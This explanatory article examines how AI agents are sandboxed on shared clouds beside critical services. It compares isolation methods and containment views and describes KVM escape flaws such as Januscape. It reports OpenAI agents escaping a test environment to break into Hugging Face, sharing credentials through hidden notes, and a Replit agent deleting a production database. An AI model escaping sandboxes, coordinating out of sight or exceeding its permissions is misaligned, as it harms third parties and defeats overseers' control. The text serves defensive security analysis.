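# Risks of running autonomous AI agents on cloud infrastructure shared with critical services

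## How clouds are shared and where agents run on them

Cloud computing means renting processors, storage and software services from a company that owns the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers, and their customers include hospitals, banks and government offices. Some of the systems these customers run are critical services, meaning that their failure would endanger health, payments, public administration or safety. The same providers now rent machines to people who run AI agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code, using tools and acting on other systems, often with nobody checking each step.

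*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside as ways agents can cause harm. Whether any of these could hurt a hospital depends on what the hospital and the agent share, and in a cloud they may share a lot. Providers call each customer a tenant, and co-tenancy means that different tenants use the same cloud machines or supporting services. Co-tenancy is a large part of why clouds are cheap, since a machine that serves many tenants is seldom idle. Agents strengthen the incentive to pack tenants tightly, because they work in bursts and then wait. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) describes agent workloads growing towards tens or hundreds of millions of mostly idle instances, and introduces Google software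 that moves agents on and off ready machines in real time.

### One request and one session

Suppose a nurse opens a patient's chart just as a programmer at an unrelated company asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Both their employers rent from the same cloud provider in the same region, a group of data centres in one area.

The nurse's request reaches the provider's front-end servers, which end the encrypted connection, filter out attack traffic and pass the request to the hospital's virtual machine (VM). A VM is a simulated computer that runs beside others on one physical machine but has its own kernel, the core of an operating system that controls memory, files and devices. The provider's identity service gives the records software in the VM a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets software act under an identity. The software uses it to show the database that it may read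 the chart, and the database then fetches the chart from storage, usually on other machines across the internal network.

The programmer's session, by contrast, needs a computer that does not exist yet. The request goes to the control plane, the set of cloud systems that create, configure, authorise and delete resources. The control plane checks the request, and a scheduler picks a physical host. The host starts a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach. Claude Code, a coding agent, usually works on the programmer's own computer, but it also offers cloud sessions, which run by default on machines that Anthropic manages. In a cloud session, the agent copies the programmer's repository into an isolated VM, makes its changes and sends back a branch for review. It may also download packages or call outside services, and this outgoing traffic is called egress.

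| Layer | What the hospital and the coding agent may have in common | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | A data centre with its electricity and cooling | Placement in different zones of the region |
| Network | Cables, switches, front-end servers | Virtual networks, firewall rules, encryption |
| Physical host | Processor, caches, memory chips | Placement on different hosts; memory protection in the processor |
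| Hypervisor | The software that runs VMs on the host | The correctness of that software |
| Kernel | Nothing, if each has its own VM; the whole kernel, if both use ordinary containers | The kernel's own checks |
| Storage | Disks and the servers that manage them | Access checks and encryption keys |
| Identity service | The systems that issue and check credentials | The permissions attached to each identity |
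| Control plane | The systems that create and delete machines | Authorisation checks and quotas |

Google Cloud documents most of these layers for Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' containers. A scheduler assigns each container to an "app server", a machine that serves many tenants and creates the sandboxes for their code. A metadata server gives each sandbox its own credentials, and the control plane writes each customer's settings to two Google databases, Spanner and Bigtable. All of it runs on Borg, the cluster system that also runs Gmail and YouTube.

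A customer with enough money can rent a physical host that no other customer uses. It has much less choice about the identity service and the control plane, which nearly all customers in a region share, although providers build a few separate regions for governments. A control-plane fault stops new agent sessions from starting, but the hospital's VM is already running and can usually keep serving nurses, at least until the hospital needs to replace or enlarge it.

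### Containers, microVMs and virtual machines

A container is a packaged program kept apart from others by the operating system kernel they all share. The kernel shows each container only its own files and running programs, so each appears to have a computer to itself. But programs in every container make system calls to that same kernel whenever they open a file or send data. A serious flaw in how the kernel handles a call can therefore let a program escape its container and reach the others. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, classes containers as weaker isolation than microVMs for this reason.

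gVisor, an open-source program from Google, narrows that opening. Google's *Deploying Secure AI Agents on GKE* describes it as a specialised guest kernel for each container which intercepts the program's system calls. This guest kernel runs as an ordinary program, in what engineers call user space, and answers most calls itself, so the untrusted code has little direct contact with the host's kernel. According to Google Cloud, gVisor's small codebase leaves less to attack, and most changes to it use memory-safe methods, which rule out a common class of programming error. Containers under gVisor still have the host kernel beneath them.

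VMs move the boundary lower. Each VM has its own full kernel, and a hypervisor runs the VMs on a physical host and keeps them apart. Code that takes complete control of its VM's kernel still needs a guest-to-host escape, a break from inside the VM into the physical machine that runs it, to reach the neighbours. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts quickly and offers few simulated devices to attack. AWS runs its Lambda and Fargate services on a microVM system called Firecracker, Prasakis notes, and commercial agent-sandbox companies such as E2B and Vercel have taken the same approach. A full VM, which a hospital would normally rent for a records system, runs a wider range of operating systems but gives hostile code more simulated devices to probe. Both kinds of VM share the hypervisor and the hardware with their neighbours.

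With sole tenancy, a customer rents a whole physical machine so that no other customer's software runs on it. The customer's own VMs still share one hypervisor, and the machine still uses the provider's network, storage, identity service and control plane.

Products often combine these methods, so a label such as "container" is a poor guide to how well a workload is isolated. Cloud Run accepts containers, but Google Cloud puts a boundary equivalent to a VM around each running instance and a second layer, a software kernel, inside it. Google Cloud warns that if a customer places several containers in one instance, the boundary between them is weaker than the one around the instance. Prasakis cautions that security depends on implementation as well as design. This applies to every method here, including hypervisors, in which researchers have published flaws.

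### The model and its tools run on different machines

When an agent runs in a sandbox, the AI model it uses is usually somewhere else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent and model work together. A program called the runtime sends the model the user's request, the session history and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to write, the runtime executes it, adds the result to the earlier messages and sends them all back to the model. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit on steps.

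Large models need racks of specialised processors, while an agent's tools need only a small, ordinary computer. The default machines in AWS's agent-hosting service have no graphics processors, according to AWS's *Instances*, but they work with any model. AWS lists models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the choices. The agent therefore normally reaches its model over a network, and the model may run on another company's servers. Microsoft's hosted agents are similar. The customer's agent code runs in a sandbox and uses its own identity to call models, tools and other Azure services.

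For isolation, the machine that runs the agent's tools matters most, because the model's text becomes a running command there, with access to files, credentials and a network connection. An agent's commands do not ordinarily run on the servers that hold the model. But many customers depend on those servers at once, so a fault there could stop many agents or, at worst, mix up customers' data.

The loop can run inside or outside the sandbox, and companies disagree about which is better. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* treats the environment that runs the loop as trusted and tells customers to send risky code to a separate sandbox, where it cannot reach credentials held in the runtime. AWS runs the agent's program and the commands it executes in one microVM. Any code there can obtain the credentials of the agent's assigned role, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*,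 so a customer who grants that role broad permissions also grants them to whatever code the model writes. Anthropic has tried both arrangements. It first ran the desktop version of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, entirely inside a VM, then moved the loop out because the whole product was unusable when the VM failed to start. Anthropic judged the loss of security minimal, since the VM still confined the code. In cloud sessions, the loop and the code run together in one temporary sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. That sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, while the more powerful tokens, for connected services such as email, are kept outside it.

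### What the hosting products use

The main products have mostly settled on a separate kernel for each session or sandbox, by one method or another.

AWS runs each user session in AgentCore Runtime in a dedicated microVM for at most eight hours, then terminates the microVM and wipes its memory. The web browser and other tools that AWS supplies to agents also run in dedicated microVMs, according to AWS's *Session management*.

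Microsoft also relies on virtualisation. *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* describes microVMs, each with its own kernel, which the company sells for running untrusted code from several tenants. An older product for running model-written code uses Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, to isolate each session (*Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*). When Microsoft previewed a new version of its hosted agents in April, it called sharing a container across agent sessions unsafe because agents write files, execute arbitrary code and hold sensitive context (*Introducing the new hosted agents in Foundry Agent Service*, 2026). Ordinary web services let many users share an instance, which works well enough for web pages.

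Google's isolation methods vary more between products. Agent Sandbox, an add-on for customers who run their own clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), became generally available in May 2026. It uses gVisor by default, and customers can substitute Kata Containers, which wraps each workload in a lightweight VM. The cluster's machines are normally VMs belonging to one customer, so gVisor mainly separates that customer's sandboxes from each other, while the VM boundary separates them from other companies' workloads. Cloud Run offers both gVisor and microVM environments. For the sandboxes on its managed agent platform, Google Cloud says only that it uses "secure container sandboxing" and refers readers to two open-source projects for the architecture. One of them, Agent Substrate, builds on the same secure runtime as Agent Sandbox, which suggests but does not confirm that the managed sandboxes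 use gVisor.

Anthropic uses gVisor containers for code that Claude runs in its chat product, claude.ai, and gives each Claude Code cloud session its own VM. Cloud sessions left preview on 23 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*.

AWS sells one clear exception to the separate-kernel pattern, an option called Instances that it added in August 2026. Instances runs agents on VMs in the customer's own account for up to 14 days, with optional graphics processors, and the customer could also run a model there beside the tools. Several agents can share one VM, but AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that no security boundary separates them, even if they run in separate containers or processes, so they must all trust one another. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS presents Instances as a complement to microVMs and encourages designs in which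 a coordinating agent in a microVM hands long jobs to workers on Instances.

The products differ more in what an agent can reach over the network. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Agent Sandbox on GKE blocks connections by default, as does the sandbox described in Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Azure's sandboxes allow egress only to hosts on an approved list, according to InfoQ's *Run Untrusted AI Agent Code Safely with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* (2026). Cowork's cloud sessions send all egress through a proxy outside the sandbox, and enterprise customers start with no network access. AWS leaves more to the customer, who chooses between a public and a private network and writes the rules for outgoing traffic. An agent in a microVM with open egress can attack a hospital over the internet without exploiting a hypervisor flaw.

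### Three different things people mean by sharing

A warning that agents "share a cloud with hospitals" can describe three situations, with different barriers.

The most dramatic form of sharing is two companies on one host. The programmer's sandbox and the hospital's VM run on the same physical machine, separated by the provider's hypervisor. Harm could reach the hospital only through a guest-to-host escape, exhaustion of the machine's capacity, or a side channel, which is an unintended leak of data through timing or other traces in shared hardware. Outsiders can rarely tell how often a critical service and an agent share a host, because the provider decides the placement and may well keep agent sandboxes on separate hosts.

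The separation between two workloads in one company's account depends on the permissions, network rules and groupings the company has set up. Suppose the hospital itself deploys an agent to sort referral letters in the account that holds its records system. The agent might have a credential for the patient database, or a network route to it, and then even the strongest hypervisor would not stop the agent from reaching it. The defaults do not always separate workloads much. Sandboxes in one Azure group share an identity, virtual network and quota, and agents on Google's managed service share an environment whenever the customer supplies the same environment identifier. AWS does not check that an AgentCore session belongs to the end user who asks for it. If a hospital's application calls AgentCore under one identity for all its staff, and does not itself tie sessions to people, one user could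 send requests into another's session.

Two companies can also depend on the same supporting service without sharing a host or account. According to GitHub's documentation, the code-hosting company, which Microsoft owns, runs its Copilot coding agent's cloud sessions on Azure Container Apps Sandboxes. InfoQ lists Microsoft's hosted agents and Azure Container Apps Express, a general application service, as users of the same infrastructure. A fault in that infrastructure could affect all three. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one failed or compromised component can damage. The blast radius of an identity service or a control plane may be a whole region. Sole tenancy does not protect a hospital from such a failure, so the hospital would need to be able to keep working without the service or switch to another region or provider.

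### Who is responsible for which barrier

Providers publish a division of security duties called the shared responsibility model. Broadly, the provider secures the machines and services it runs, and the customer secures what it puts on them and decides who may use it. For AgentCore, AWS is responsible for the physical infrastructure, microVM isolation, operating system kernel patches and service availability. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, permissions, network rules, container updates and matching sessions to users. The customer is also responsible for defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and for everything that happens inside the microVM, including any misuse of the small management program that AWS installs there.

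In the hospital's case, this makes the provider responsible for isolating the hospital from other customers' agents, and the hospital responsible for most of what separates its own agent from its own records. The provider must keep supporting services running, but the hospital decides how much to depend on them. With Instances, AWS still patches and replaces the VMs, but they are in the customer's account, and the customer becomes responsible for isolating mutually untrusted agents from each other.

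Many organisations will never deal directly with the company whose hypervisor confines their agent. A programmer using Copilot's cloud sessions has an agreement with GitHub, which supplies the identity, policy and billing layer, while Azure supplies the sandbox. If a hospital buys an agent from a software firm that rents its sandbox through a similar intermediary, the duties pass through at least three parties. The hospital may have to ask its supplier what kind of sandbox the agent runs in, who can change its egress rules and whose credentials it holds.

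## Three views on how agents should be contained

Cloud companies, AI developers and security researchers disagree about how much an agent differs from the untrusted programs that public clouds have always run. On the ordinary-tenant view, an agent is another potentially hostile customer program, and existing barriers will contain it if people use them properly. On the stricter-containment view, those barriers are not enough, because agents search for weaknesses and keep trying. On the separation view, high-risk agents and critical services should be kept off shared infrastructure altogether. Many people accept parts of more than one view.

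### The agent as an ordinary hostile tenant

Almost anyone with a payment card can rent a virtual machine, so a cloud provider has to plan for criminal customers. In a June 2024 description of its infrastructure, Google Cloud says that the design assumes no trust between the services running on it. It also says that riskier workloads get more layers of isolation, such as running arbitrary code for customers of Compute Engine, its VM rental service. The reasoning is that if the VM boundary can hold code written by a hostile person, it can hold the same code written by a model.

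In AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, Gabriel Fuentes and Daniel Deter apply the idea directly to agents, telling US government agencies to treat an agent as code. The customer's own software carries out whatever the model proposes, so a hospital that already limits what its software may do can put an agent under the same limits, which "do not change based on what the model thinks". Fuentes and Deter grade agents at four levels of autonomy, from systems that only answer questions to fully autonomous ones. Higher levels require more filtering, monitoring and evaluation, but the computing environment, private network and encryption stay the same at every level, so they do not treat autonomy alone as a reason for stronger isolation.

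Mark Ryland, Riggs Goodman and Todd MacDermid are more guarded in AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's reply to a January 2026 request for advice from NIST, the US standards agency. They say agents need no new security paradigm, though existing practices must evolve. Much of what they recommend is familiar, such as code review and least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. They count two principles as new. The first is that customers should give agents autonomy gradually, one type of operation at a time, as evidence of good performance builds up. The second is that the controls that matter should be deterministic, so that the same request always gets the same answer, and should sit outside the agent, as a firewall rule does, where prompt injection cannot override them as it can a model's instructions.

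AWS calls this outer layer of control a "security box". *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026), a personal blog post by an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, illustrates its appeal with an agent that issues refunds. If the box permits only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the shop can calculate its maximum loss without predicting what the agent will do. Brooker thinks work on models' behaviour is important but cannot provide this kind of guarantee, because people want agents for their flexibility. Brooker adds that much of the work of building such boxes is already done, since cloud tools generally assume clients are malicious and restrict their access.

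Pirch and colleagues offer academic support for this view, treating the model as an untrusted user of an operating system. They tested four open-source OpenClaw-type assistants, which people run in their own environments and extend with third-party add-ons. All four fed trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same context. They also enforced file permissions at the same level of privilege as the code that processed incoming material, so an attacker who took over that code could also bypass the permissions. Operating-system designers have well-understood remedies for both mistakes, and the researchers think these would mitigate many of the flaws they found, although some agent capabilities remain insecure by design. The study left out hosted coding agents, whose environments are more tightly controlled, so its results support the general principle better than they support any cloud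 product. The chipmaker NVIDIA agrees with the principle, saying that securing agents "doesn't require reinventing security".

All of this depends on customers applying the controls, and AWS reports that 80% of organisations have adopted AI but only 10% govern it. AWS also warns customers that their existing threat models, which set out who might attack them and how, probably do not account for autonomous agents. A defender of the ordinary-tenant view can reply that customers who neglect known controls should apply them, and that new controls will not help customers who ignore the existing ones. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, takes this view of recent incidents in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), calling them "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". AWS has a commercial interest in the argument, since it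 sells the kind of containment it recommends, but it also has long experience of running strangers' code beside the systems of banks and governments, which most of its critics lack.

Some people accept the comparison with a hostile tenant and still conclude that the rules must tighten. In *The Untrusted Tenant*, Zenla and Huang write that multi-tenant clouds "already solved the hard version of this problem", but that an agent makes up its actions as it runs. They therefore consider two controls essential. Every session needs its own identity, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct which agent did what. The boundary must also assume that the agent is compromised from its first request, because its behaviour isn't fixed and so nobody can inspect and approve it in advance. Alex Zenla is chief technology officer of Edera, which sells isolation software, so this too is partly a sales argument.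 But neither control is unusual, and a provider could require both without deciding how dangerous any particular model is.

### The case for stricter containment

In the past, most hostile tenants were people or the fixed programs they wrote. The people got tired, worked on only a few targets at once and needed time to share what they had found. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI argues that defenders have come to rely on those limits without noticing. The report followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's main lesson is that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, moves one step at a time or has to wait for somebody's attention.

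The argument starts from the possibility that an agent unable to finish its task will look for a gap in a firewall, which an ordinary program would normally never touch. OpenAI warns that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment. Large systems produce such gaps all the time, when an engineer makes a mistake or when several harmless-looking changes combine over a few weeks. A human attacker might not notice a gap before someone closes it, but agents that probe continuously are much more likely to.

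Persistence makes this worse. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to forbidden methods as they continued. The chance that they would join the break-in could rise with the difficulty of the task and how much they reasoned. Developers train agents to persist because long, difficult work requires it, so they cannot simply remove the trait.

Copies of an agent can also share what they find. In the incident, agents in separate sessions left each other notes on an internal server, and later sessions used credentials and techniques that earlier ones had posted there. Suppose one session in 100,000 found a way out of its sandbox. A provider running ten million sessions should then expect about a hundred escapes, but if the sessions could communicate, the first escape might be enough to let all the others out. This arithmetic is too simple in one respect, because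 copies of the same model may all be stopped by the same barrier or all get through the same weak point. A million sessions without an escape are also weaker evidence about the next, more capable model than a provider might assume.

OpenAI is also concerned that agents can combine small weaknesses into a path that nobody sees when assessing them separately. A security team might examine a credential with slightly broad permissions, a forgotten network route and a minor software flaw, and rate each as tolerable. Least privilege does not fully address this concern, because each permission may look justified by itself.

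Containment also has to hold until somebody responds. OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That is quick for corporate security, but it could leave an agent working for an hour. AWS acknowledges that an agent can complete an unintended action before a human has time to intervene. A barrier that only slows an attacker delays an agent less than it would a person.

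OpenAI wants several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. It is moving high-risk model code into VM-based sandboxes with two layers of network restriction. It also advises organisations to have their own AI agents attack their defences continuously, because last month's test results may no longer hold if the system has changed since.

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) agree with AWS that control belongs outside the agent, but argue that it needs stronger isolation from the agent. Existing agent systems rely on a supervisor, a program that checks each request and keeps the logs. If the agent can break into the supervisor, it can bypass the policy and alter the record of what it did, so the supervisor is only trustworthy if it is well isolated. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft's Azure research group,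 say we must "treat the agent as potentially malicious". They list the mechanisms that now separate agents from supervisors, including gVisor and the hypervisor beneath AWS's Firecracker, and conclude that these "are not sufficient". They propose putting the supervisor in a second VM and protecting both VMs with confidential computing, a set of processor features that shield a VM's memory even from the host that runs it.

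Abdollahi and colleagues trust the hypervisor much less than AWS does. AWS treats it as the foundation on which a customer can build, while they allow for the possibility that it is helping the attacker. Four of the eight researchers work for a company that rents out shared machines, so the disagreement is not simply between cloud providers and their critics. Their evidence is mixed, however, because they cite agents that escaped from containers and VMs by exploiting misconfigurations as well as software bugs, and under the ordinary-tenant view customers are supposed to fix misconfigurations.

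Others doubt that containment is enough on its own. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) covers an independent analysis of the OpenAI incident by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the model evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Axios, researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If that is right, even a provider with excellent barriers has reason to care how a model behaves when its task goes badly. Dave Vellante and Krista Case, analysts writing in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), apply the point to management. They write that AI is "no longer just another workload" but an actor inside a business process, and that companies need to decide in advance who can stop it and who pays when it causes damage.

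The OpenAI incident supports both sides. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the internal server, which a security team committed to least privilege would have objected to even before agents were involved. But the agents also exploited flaws in the server's software that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about, so OpenAI could not have patched them. OpenAI says that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", even though they make attackers far more capable. Its report is better evidence for adding barriers than for the claim that the familiar ones are obsolete.

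### The case for keeping agents and critical services apart

In its full form, the separation view is that a high-risk agent should never run on the same infrastructure as a hospital's records or a bank's payments. This view appears to have no well-known independent advocate, though experts have called for something similar in the narrower case of companies testing their own powerful models.

The design company ZURB, in its account of the OpenAI incident, reports that Stella Biderman of the AI research group EleutherAI called for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network. Biderman expects companies not to spend the money "until they're forced to". Heather Ceylan, who heads security at the storage company Box, wants developers to cut every network route out of a test environment so that nothing in it can reach working systems. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger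 Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, the journalist Kyle Alspach reports that experts told him ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models best at hacking. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* favors strict separation from production systems because a single configuration error then cannot open an escape route.

These recommendations concern developers who switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Few would apply to a programmer's coding agent, which needs to download packages and send back its changes, and an air gap would make most commercial agents useless.

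Two other arguments bear more directly on critical services. *Stopping AI agents from running riot*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Digitalisation World, proposes hardware that physically disconnects important databases and backups when monitoring software detects a rogue agent. It also recommends keeping a backup copy that no compromised agent can reach over a network. The backup is sensible whatever one thinks about agents. The disconnection works only if the software detects the agent in time, and disconnecting a hospital's patient database would also cut off the nurses who use it.

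iRexta, which rents dedicated servers, calls reliance on shared public cloud for agents "a massive compliance liability" because customers cannot control the virtualisation boundary they depend on. Customers do lack that control, but an organisation that leaves the cloud has to secure and patch its own boundary, and many hospitals would do this worse than AWS or Google.

A stronger case for separation is that cloud providers already use it for their own most valuable systems. Google Cloud says that sensitive services, including the one that assigns work to its machines and some of those that manage encryption keys, "run exclusively on dedicated machines" for extra security. Google trusts its isolation enough to spread customers' data across shared infrastructure, but it also keeps other people's code off the machines that run systems whose compromise would endanger everything else. Customers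 can get a version of the same protection through sole tenancy, and governments already require separation for some kinds of data. A hospital could reasonably argue that its intensive-care records deserve as much caution as a provider's encryption keys.

The argument for physical separation needs only modest premises. Nobody can show that a hypervisor and a processor contain no undiscovered flaws, and one serious escape into a critical service could do grave damage that is hard to reverse. Physical separation removes the danger of an escape onto a shared host whether or not such a flaw exists, so a regulator who chose it would not have to predict how good next year's agents will be at finding one. It might also cost less than it sounds, because a provider could reserve some hosts for agent sandboxes and still run many sandboxes on each one.

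Separating agents from critical services is difficult because a tenant who rents a VM doesn't have to tell the provider that it will run an agent, and a criminal wouldn't. It would probably be easier for a provider to move a hospital's systems to separate infrastructure than to find all the agents. But hospitals want to use agents too, and an agent that sorts referral letters is useful only if it can access some of the hospital's data.

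Separate hosts would still leave the two tenants connected through the identity service, the control plane and the internet. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face over the internet. Removing those connections would take separate regions, separate providers or an air gap, and each step costs more and gives up more of the benefits of cloud computing.

Unmitigated Risk's *The Rise of the Accidental Insider and the AI Attacker* ranks forms of isolation from weakest to strongest, starting with processes that share a kernel and ending with different hardware in different rooms. It says that air gaps still work when nothing else will, but adds that agents challenge even this ranking. A company deliberately gives an agent access, as it would an employee, and isolation does little to prevent misuse of access already granted.

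AWS rejects the need for general separation. It says that Nitro, the custom hardware and hypervisor beneath its VMs, can support the most sensitive workloads in a multi-tenant cloud. But it also sells dedicated hosts to customers who disagree, so a cautious hospital can buy this degree of separation without waiting for a rule to require it.

### What everyone accepts

Serious advocates of all three positions agree that one barrier is not enough. OpenAI writes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and Zenla and Huang say much the same. Google adds layers of defence as the risk rises. Anthropic advises that defences should overlap, and that restrictions on the model must compensate where restrictions on its environment are unavailable.

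They also agree that an agent should not enforce its own limits. Brooker, Ryland and colleagues, Zenla and Huang, and Abdollahi and colleagues all place enforcement where the model's output cannot override it. However, AWS expects that specialised AI agents may eventually replace some fixed rules because they could take more context into account. Abdollahi and colleagues would presumably oppose this for the last line of defence, since they object that protections built into models offer no firm guarantees.

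Few people defend human approval of every action either. Ryland and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests start approving them by reflex, and they would reserve human decisions for operations with serious consequences. Zenla and Huang think agents take more actions than any reviewer can inspect, so an organisation should limit what an unreviewed mistake can do. Ordinary containers have lost support too. Google says they are often insufficient for agent-generated code, and OpenAI now requires VM-based sandboxes for its riskier work.

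In practice, the ordinary-tenant and stricter-containment views lead to similar safeguards. They differ on how many barriers should back up the first, and on what a provider should have to prove before it runs an agent alongside a critical service.

### The questions that divide them

A hospital loses little by sharing a host with AI agents if escapes from well-run hypervisors are very rare and agents do not make them much more common. AWS's best evidence for its isolation is a mathematical proof about the component that keeps VMs apart on its newest Arm-based machines. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it shows that no unauthorised party can read or change a VM's private data. The proof covers the basic operations that start, run and shut down a VM, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which translates source code for the processor, work correctly. Testing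 can check only some cases, whereas a proof covers every case within its assumptions, so this is a serious answer to the fear that agents will search tirelessly for flaws. But it applies to only some machines from one provider, and an attacker can look for flaws where the assumptions fail.

Side channels could matter even if no hypervisor ever failed, because they leak data through hardware that both tenants legitimately use. AWS says in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that customers' VMs never use the same processor core at the same time, which rules out the arrangement that most published attacks have needed. Some VMs still share a larger, outer cache. Abdollahi and colleagues, who set out to contain malicious agents, do not claim to eliminate every timing channel. If a neighbour can use the remaining channels to extract useful secrets from a real cloud machine, sole tenancy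 becomes much easier to justify for hospitals and banks. Otherwise, protection against hypervisor flaws has to justify its price.

There is also disagreement about whether agents can break out and whether they will try. These are separate questions, since a model may be able to escape but almost never try, or may try often and fail. The ordinary-tenant view already assumes that tenants are hostile, so it holds even if agents misbehave, provided they are no better at escaping than the attackers the barriers were designed to stop. OpenAI describes the July incident as an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Even if that is correct, a provider that runs enough sessions will encounter unusual combinations.

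The best way to protect a particular hospital may depend mostly on how harm would reach it. Zenla and Huang point to a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes, with no attacker and no exploit. If most damage happens this way, tighter permissions will protect patients better than stronger hypervisors or separate machines. If harm comes mainly through failures in shared supporting services, the hospital needs a way to keep working without them, and it hardly matters which VMs share a machine with its own. The case for separate hosts is strongest if agents can cross from one tenant to another on the same machine.

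Finally, they differ over whether existing rules cover any of this. Ryland and colleagues want NIST to extend its current frameworks to agents rather than replace them. Vellante and Case think the division of duties between cloud provider and customer is no longer adequate, because it assigns responsibility by infrastructure layer, while an agent's authority passes along a chain of model developers, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. A hospital might find that every company in the chain had secured its own layer but none had the duty, or even the means, to stop the agent.

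## Whether virtual machines keep tenants apart

A cloud provider that treats agents as ordinary tenants relies on its hypervisor to contain them. Between June and August 2026, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published three guest-to-host escapes from KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, according to The Hacker News (2026). Many clouds, including Google's, run on KVM, so the escapes tested both its isolation and how quickly providers can repair it.

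### Why hypervisors fail

A hypervisor has to act on information that its guests supply, and a hostile guest can supply anything it likes.

Memory is the hardest part to isolate. A VM uses its own memory addresses, and the hypervisor maintains tables that translate them into real locations on the host. If an entry is wrong, a VM may be able to read or change memory that belongs to the host or another tenant. Running VMs inside a VM, known as nested virtualisation, makes isolation harder because the inner VM's addresses need translating twice, and the outer VM writes one of the two sets of tables. The KVM hypervisor merges the two sets into shadow tables, which it must keep correct even though the outer VM can change its own tables at any time.

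Virtual devices cause similar trouble. A VM's disk and network card are usually software imitations. The guest writes requests to memory, and a program on the host carries them out. That program has to check every size and address in a request. Venom, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2015, was in QEMU, a widely used program that imitates devices.

MicroVMs emulate fewer devices but can still have flaws of this kind. In April 2026 AWS disclosed a flaw in Firecracker, its microVM software, that let a guest write outside the memory set aside for one part of the device system. An attacker with administrator rights in the guest could crash the Firecracker process or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) lists versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0 as affected, so operators needed a later release. Running code on the host would have been far more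 serious than a crash, which would mostly have hurt the attacker because Firecracker runs a separate process for each microVM.

### Januscape

Kim's second escape, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), exploited an error in KVM's shadow tables that had been in Linux since August 2010. KVM sometimes reused a table page that it had set up for a different kind of mapping. It then lost track of one record, which kept pointing to memory after KVM had released it for other uses. This is called a use-after-free, and an attacker who can influence what fills the released memory may be able to corrupt the kernel.

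The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes the repair as one extra check before KVM reuses a page. An earlier fix had closed a closely related hole but left this one open, according to the developers' description reproduced in Red Hat's *Bug 2497033 (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026). *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*, a notice from VirtFusion, which sells software to hosting firms, therefore tells operators to confirm that their kernel contains both fixes.

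The attack worked only if the host had an Intel or AMD processor, the attacker had administrator rights inside a VM, and that VM could use nested virtualisation. Anyone who rents an ordinary cloud VM gets administrator rights. An attacker without them could first exploit another flaw to gain them, as Kim pointed out in SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*. Nested virtualisation was the more restrictive condition, although VirtFusion notes that it is on by default in current Linux kernels.

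An agent could not have used Januscape from inside a sandbox without nested virtualisation, but some methods of confining agents require that feature. If a customer rents a VM and runs each agent in a lightweight VM inside it, for example with Kata Containers, the provider has to allow nesting on the host. The agent would still have to break out of the inner VM and take control of the outer one before it could attack the host. A hostile customer already controls the outer VM, and allowing nesting weakens the only barrier between that customer and the host.

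The code that Kim published crashes the host. Kim also described a private version that runs commands on the host with full administrator rights, which would give an attacker control of every VM there. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, a notice for users of the Linux distribution Ubuntu, said only that some reports claimed a full exploit existed. The cloud company VEXXHOST attributed the host takeover to Kim and noted that the code for it was unpublished.

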